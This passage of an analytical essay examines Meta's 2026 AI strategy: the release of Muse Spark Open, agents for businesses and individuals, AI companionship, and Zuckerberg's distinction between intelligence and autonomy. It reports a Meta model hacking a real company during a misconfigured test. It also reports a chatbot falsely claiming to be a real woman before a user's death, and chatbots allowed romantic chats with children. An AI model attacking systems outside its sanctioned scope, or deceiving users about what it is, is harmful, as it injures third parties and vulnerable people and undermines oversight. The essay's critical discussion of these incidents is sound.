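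Outside analysts mostly gave commercial reasons for Meta's return to openness. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and to gain a political argument for government support. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to customers' rising costs for running AI and their desire for more control over it. Patience saw openness as a way for Meta to reach people through hardware it does not control.

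Zuckerberg's requests fit the political explanation. He asked the U.S. government to remove restrictions on training data that, he said, put American open models at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and he defended the freedom to train one model on another's output. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models because, he argued, it would leave people with worse AI and concentrate it in fewer hands. That position fits his argument about power, and it would also leave Meta facing its strongest open competitors.

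### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta kept improving its closed models while it prepared the open one. It launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, and Wang called it better than any current Chinese model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights. Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta described the new series as its most capable models, offered Muse Wonder to outside developers, and gave the Full version to subscribers to Muse Code, its coding product.

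Three days later Meta released Muse Spark Open, which was the promised version 1.2 with extra safety training (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The weights came out 71 days after the closed version, and by then Meta had launched three stronger models: Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta appears to have released no newer open-weight language model by early December 2026.

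Wang also stated the policy more plainly than Zuckerberg had. He said Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities," according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin calls this close to the opposite of Zuckerberg's remark five weeks earlier that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. That is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg was objecting to laboratories that keep a model entirely to themselves, and outsiders can use Muse Wonder. But they can use it only on Meta's terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer most of their models in the same way.

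The licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter than Glimmer's. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that products must display the words "Built with Muse", that users must accept a list of permitted uses, and that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement. The terms also cover the model's output, so it is legally uncertain whether developers can train other models on that output. Meta had dropped a similar restriction with Llama 3.1, and in his August essay Zuckerberg had defended learning from other models as an important principle. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

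The EU's AI Act, which Constantin suggests as another possible influence, probably explains little. It spares developers of free and open models some paperwork, but not for models that pose what the law calls systemic risk, as the most capable ones are likely to do. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict use above a certain number of users, so a limit based on revenue might disqualify Muse Spark Open as well.

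### What 816 billion parameters mean

In 2023, Zuckerberg illustrated how early a stage Llama was at by saying that competing models were about ten times its size. The first Llama had 65 billion parameters, which would put those competitors at roughly 650 billion. Meta has now given away a larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 12.6 times as many as the first Llama.

But Muse Spark Open uses only about 42 billion parameters, or 5% of its total, for each token. Its design, called a mixture of experts, selects some groups of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle. The first Llama used all 65 billion of its parameters for every token. The new model is therefore 12.6 times larger than the first Llama in total parameters but about a third smaller in active ones.

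The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs. Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes each. Together they have 1,024 gigabytes, or about 1.25 bytes per parameter. Developers often store parameters at two bytes each, but that would take 1,632 gigabytes, so the desktop version must round them to save space. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 816 gigabytes and leave 208 for everything else.

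The number of active parameters matters more for speed. Each computer can read about 1,200 gigabytes a second from memory. At one byte per parameter, the active parameters take up 42 gigabytes, which takes 0.035 seconds to read and would allow at most about 29 tokens a second. If the computer had to read all 816 gigabytes for each token, the limit would be about 1.5 tokens a second. Actual speeds depend on how the two machines share the work, but reading only the active parameters makes it practical to run such a large model on a desk.

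How much the model could help someone plan an attack depends on what Meta trained it on and how well the training worked, so neither number measures it. Size limits who can run the model at home, but several companies already rent out access to Muse Spark Open, so someone without two expensive computers can still use it.

### Safety or competition?

The October 2026 decisions do little to separate the two explanations, because safety and competition both favored releasing Muse Spark Open and keeping Muse Wonder closed. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open well ahead of other American open models but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were already available. Releasing it gave attackers little they could not already download, and gave Meta a chance to win back developers. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and level with the best models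 from OpenAI and Google, so its weights would have been more useful to both attackers and Meta's competitors.

Meta's earlier decisions are more revealing. It released Llama's weights while it was behind and wanted Llama to become a standard. It stopped releasing weights after Llama 4 failed and Chinese developers overtook it in open models, when it also had a new training method to protect. It then released the weights of an older model once it had better ones to offer. If Meta withheld the first Muse Spark's weights because the model was dangerous, it needed to explain why a more capable successor was safe to release six months later. Extra safety training is part of an answer only if it still works after users train the model further.

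The business reason for openness has also weakened, as one would expect from the 2024 letter. Meta now has a service for developers and a coding product with subscribers, and it could lose customers if it gave away its best model. Zuckerberg writes in the August essay that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". He is writing about the United States and its rivals, but such a lead is also valuable to a company.

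Wang's rule fits this pattern too. Under a safety rule, Meta would keep a model closed if it had abilities too dangerous to release, until society had better defences or equally capable models were available anyway. Meta does have safety thresholds of this kind, but Wang's rule covers "our most powerful models", which depends on how a model compares with the rest of Meta's range. Muse Wonder will stop being one of them when Meta builds better models, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

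There is still a reasonable safety argument for releasing models late. While a model is closed, its developer can see how people misuse it and fix the problems it finds, and others have time to repair their software. Meta used the ten weeks before releasing Muse Spark Open at least partly for safety training. Muse Wonder will be the next test of Meta's motives. If Meta publishes the model's weights as soon as it has something better to sell, competition will explain the delay better than safety does. Competition will explain much less if Meta keeps the weights closed after other companies' open models have caught up, because the weights will have lost most of their commercial value.

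## Agents for businesses, creators and everyone else

Zuckerberg predicted in 2023 that people would deal with many AIs, each working for a different business, creator or individual. Automated advertising has come closest to what he described. Business agents are growing quickly from a small base, and creators' agents have had a less certain start. Meta now promises individuals one agent that handles everything. None of these products requires open weights. The newest also raise the question, which he discussed near the end of the interview, of how much people should let an AI do on its own.

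### Many AIs or one

Zuckerberg considered this forecast the biggest difference between his plans and those of OpenAI and Google. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said other companies were each building "the one singular AI" (0:43), such as ChatGPT or Google's Bard. He expected people to want many AIs, as they use many apps and rely on different people for different things.

His best argument is that a shop that sends its customers to an AI wants to be sure the AI will sell only the shop's products, whereas a general assistant might recommend a competitor's (0:45). The shop and the shopper want different things, so one AI can't fully serve both, however capable it becomes.

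Creators, who build a following by posting online, don't have time to talk to every fan (0:44). An AI with something of a popular musician's personality could chat with her fans or tell them about her next concert. Zuckerberg also imagined AIs for everyone else, including assistants, mentors, life coaches and tutors. When his children got stuck while learning to code, they had to wait for him to help. He expected them to have an endlessly patient coding tutor designed for a five-year-old and a seven-year-old (0:55).

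The argument about shops doesn't extend to these personal roles. A tutor and an assistant work for the same person, and one AI can change its tone to suit each role. Someone might still want to keep them separate, for example so that the AI that handles her job applications doesn't have access to what she told her AI life coach.

### Do many agents need open weights?

Zuckerberg said that having many AIs "aligns well" with open source, because both let a wide community do more of the building (0:47). Having many AIs doesn't require open source, though, and he didn't say it did. A developer can make thousands of agents from a single closed model, without changing its weights, by giving each agent its own written instructions, documents such as a price list, and tools such as a booking system. Five months after the interview, OpenAI let customers build their own versions of ChatGPT this way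 without writing code.

Businesses can also choose among suppliers without having access to any model's weights. *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta made it easier for brands to set up the agent they prefer. A shop can choose an agent that runs on an open or a closed model, and its customers may never know which kind it uses.

Open weights make a business less dependent on its AI supplier and let it keep customers' messages on its own computers. But a shop that sells through WhatsApp still depends on Meta to reach its customers, and for many agents, access to the messaging service may matter more than access to a model's weights. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would bar general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp's business service starting in January 2026, while letting companies keep their customer service bots.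 The European Commission opened a competition investigation into the policy in December 2025.

### Shops and advertisers

Zuckerberg wanted every small business to have an agent for sales and customer support (0:31). Meta's version answers customers on WhatsApp and Messenger. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, it handled 10 million conversations a week in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1 million at the start of the year. In June Meta introduced an agent that is also meant to help with a company's daily operations (Reuters, *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent*, 2026).

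Tenfold growth in a few months is impressive, but Meta's apps have about 3.6 billion daily users, so this was roughly one conversation a week for every 360 of them. The figure also doesn't show how often the agent solved the customer's problem.

Zuckerberg's example for advertising was a dog walker who tells Meta what he offers and that he wants customers (0:48). Meta then creates the advertisement and finds the right people to show it to. Advertisers already used A/B testing, in which they show two versions to different groups and keep the one that does better. Zuckerberg said the new part was AI that could come up with the versions to test (0:49).

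By July 2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. PPC Land puts the figure at 8 million a quarter earlier and 4 million a few months before that. The count includes businesses that use a single tool, so it doesn't show how many have handed over the whole job.

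Underneat, an online clothing brand in India, went further and let Meta's software manage the audience, placement and budget for campaigns it had been setting up by hand. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that purchases rose by 13%, PPC Land reports. Companies choose successful customers as examples for earnings calls, so the usual gain may be smaller. PYMNTS reports that advertisers using Meta's video tool had conversion rates more than 3% higher in tests, meaning that a larger share of the people they reached bought something or took another intended step.

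The dog walker also has to trust Meta. He wants customers as cheaply as possible, while Meta earns more when he spends more. Meta's software also places the ads and measures their results. By Zuckerberg's reasoning about shops, the dog walker might want a separate agent to check what Meta bills him.

### Creators and AI characters

In September 2023 Meta announced its first AI characters, 28 in all, several with celebrities' faces. They differed from the creator agents Zuckerberg had described, which would represent the creators themselves. Kendall Jenner, for example, appeared as Billie, an invented big-sister figure. Meta dropped the celebrity characters within a year.

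AI Studio, which Meta opened in the United States in July 2024, was much closer to the forecast. Anyone could make a character, and creators could make an AI version of themselves to answer followers on Instagram. In December 2024, the Financial Times reported that users had made hundreds of thousands of characters but had kept most of them private. Many people apparently wanted an AI for their own conversations rather than one to answer fans.

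The 24-hour limit gives a creator a stronger reason to want such an agent than it gives a fan. An AI can give out concert dates as well as the musician can, but part of the appeal of a personal reply is that the musician chose to spend time on it, and an agent that replies to everyone can't offer that.

### Companionship

Fridman asked whether people would have some AI friends on Meta's services, and Zuckerberg thought they would (0:52). He mentioned Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot in China that he believed had tens of millions of users, many of them quite attached to it. He also said most people have fewer friends than they would like. His main aim was still to connect people with each other, for instance through an assistant that suggests how to celebrate a friend's birthday (0:53).

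Attachment is good evidence that people want companionship, but it also makes a badly designed companion more dangerous, because people act on what a trusted friend tells them. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta rules document allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

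Reuters also described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie, a successor to the Jenner character, assured him it was a real woman and gave him an address in New York City. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and later died. Meta declined to comment on his death.

Meta could have prevented much of this by forbidding its chatbots to flirt with children or claim to be human. The reports are therefore evidence about Meta's judgement more than about AI companionship in general. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

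It is harder to tell whether a better-run companion would make people less lonely, and experiments have given mixed results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with another person. Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and found that heavier chatbot users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not how much people used it, so the cause is uncertain. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot may relieve loneliness in the short term without helping people who use it habitually.

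### One agent for everything

By 2026 Zuckerberg was putting more emphasis on a single agent for each person. In Meta's August essay, he promises one that understands its owner and works day and night on relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. He writes that his own agent watches him exercise and gives feedback, plans recipes for him and his daughter, and orders the ingredients. A few weeks earlier, MediaPost reports, he had told investors it was "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have such an agent in five years.

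He has not entirely given up the idea of many agents. In the transcript of Meta's April earnings call (Meta, 2026), he says that personal and business agents will work together in an ecosystem. For example, a shopper's agent might ask a shop's agent about delivery, with each representing its owner's interests. But he now expects the personal agent to do most of the jobs he once divided among an assistant, a coach and a tutor. For its user, such an agent would be close to the singular AI he had attributed to his competitors.

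Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in early September 2026. It had 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). On 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). Ten million is about one in 38 people in the two countries.

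According to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026), about a quarter of the people who set up Muse used it on a given day, which would be some 2.5 million people. More than a quarter of weekly users shopped with it, and their average purchase was above $200. These are strong figures for a product less than two months old, though curiosity may account for some of the early use.

Shopping agents raise the problem of loyalty again. A shop doesn't want an AI that might favour its competitors, and a shopper has similar reason to be wary of an agent whose owner makes most of its money from advertisers. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. Meta has little reason to bias the agent's advice if that money comes from subscriptions, but if it comes from sellers, the user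 may find it hard to tell whether Muse chose a $200 jacket because it was the best one.

Putting everything in one agent also makes a security failure more serious. In September, security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware already on a Mac could take control of the owner's Muse agent. Columbus reports that Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone, and that Meta fixed the flaw within a day. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports that another researcher found a way into the virtual machine (a separate, simulated computer) that Muse gives each user.

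In October Meta suspended the sharing of Muse chats after researchers gained access to 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents (Washenko, 2026, *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*). The August essay had promised that people could trust their agents with all their personal content. New software often has faults like these, but they do more damage when the same agent can spend its owner's money and knows about their health. Several agents with narrower jobs would limit the damage. This is a good reason for having many AIs, though Zuckerberg didn't give it in 2023.

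### Intelligence and autonomy

In the interview, Zuckerberg argued that debates about AI safety confuse how intelligent a system is with how independently it acts (2:13). He compared AI to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, where he said thinking happens. In his account, the neocortex predicts and reasons, but it serves older and simpler brain structures by helping them satisfy basic impulses. A very intelligent AI might likewise remain a tool that extends human thinking.

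His example of the opposite case is a virus, which has almost no intelligence but spreads by itself and can do great harm (2:15). He concluded that policymakers should concentrate on autonomy and work out how to govern it before anyone builds systems that can make many decisions on their own or gives them goals (2:16).

Zuckerberg was right that intelligence and autonomy can exist separately. The Morris worm, a small program that a student released in 1988, disrupted thousands of computers with almost no intelligence. A far more capable model that only answers questions can't do that unless someone acts on its answers. Still, defenders can study a simple worm and block it, because it can't generate a new plan. An autonomous system that can is harder to stop, so intelligence matters a good deal once a system has autonomy.

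The brain analogy is weaker. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen explain why neuroscientists reject the idea of a newer, rational brain layered over a primitive one. Parts of the neocortex also help people resist impulses and follow plans for years, which suggests that the neocortex doesn't merely serve those impulses.

Even if Zuckerberg had the anatomy right, the analogy would not be very reassuring. Humans can do far more harm than lizards, and they need a neocortex to do it. It makes little difference to the victims whether the neocortex had its own goals or served a simpler part of the brain. An obedient and very intelligent AI could similarly make a person with bad intentions much more dangerous.

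Autonomy is also easy to add to an intelligent model. A typical agent in 2026 consists of a language model and a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries out that step using a web browser or some other tool, and gives the model the result. The same model can answer questions in a chat window. In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that commercial pressure would push developers to build agents, because an AI that acts is more useful than one that only advises. Muse fits that prediction, since ordering the ingredients saves its owner more time than listing them.

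### The break-in during a Meta test

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a configuration mistake by Irregular, an independent company that tests its models, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. The mistake gave the model internet access. The model then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Meta's statement, quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

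Irregular said that Anthropic had disclosed the same problem with the test environment a week earlier. It denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox (an environment meant to isolate it) or done anything sophisticated. Claims Journal also cites a report by The Information, whose sources identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and said it had altered the victim's internal systems. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective.

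This was a test, so it is not evidence that the agents Meta offers to customers were breaking into companies. Testers often ask a model to attack something to measure its hacking ability. If the model misidentified a real company as part of the exercise, that is less alarming than if it had identified the company as real and attacked anyway.

The incident partly supports Zuckerberg's distinction. The configuration mistake didn't make the model more intelligent, but it gave the model the freedom to do harm. But that freedom would have mattered much less if the model had been unable to find and use a security flaw. If The Information identified the model correctly, it was the one that scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym. A low score on a difficult hacking test evidently doesn't mean a model is harmless to a company with weaker defences.

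Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was taken aback that AI companies had not been monitoring such tests in real time. According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked how anyone could control something far more capable and called for a pause in advanced AI development. The break-in is stronger evidence for Moussouris's complaint, because a correct setting would have prevented it and someone watching the test might have stopped it. It supports Aguirre's worry less directly, by showing that developers can fail at simple precautions before the harder problems arrive.

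Zuckerberg's proposal to govern autonomy is harder to carry out with the open models he defended in the same interview. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it in a loop, choose its tools and leave it running, and Meta can't switch it off the way it can switch off Muse. Others would have to control it, such as the companies that rent out computers or the banks that process an agent's payments. Claims Journal reports that in August the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models.
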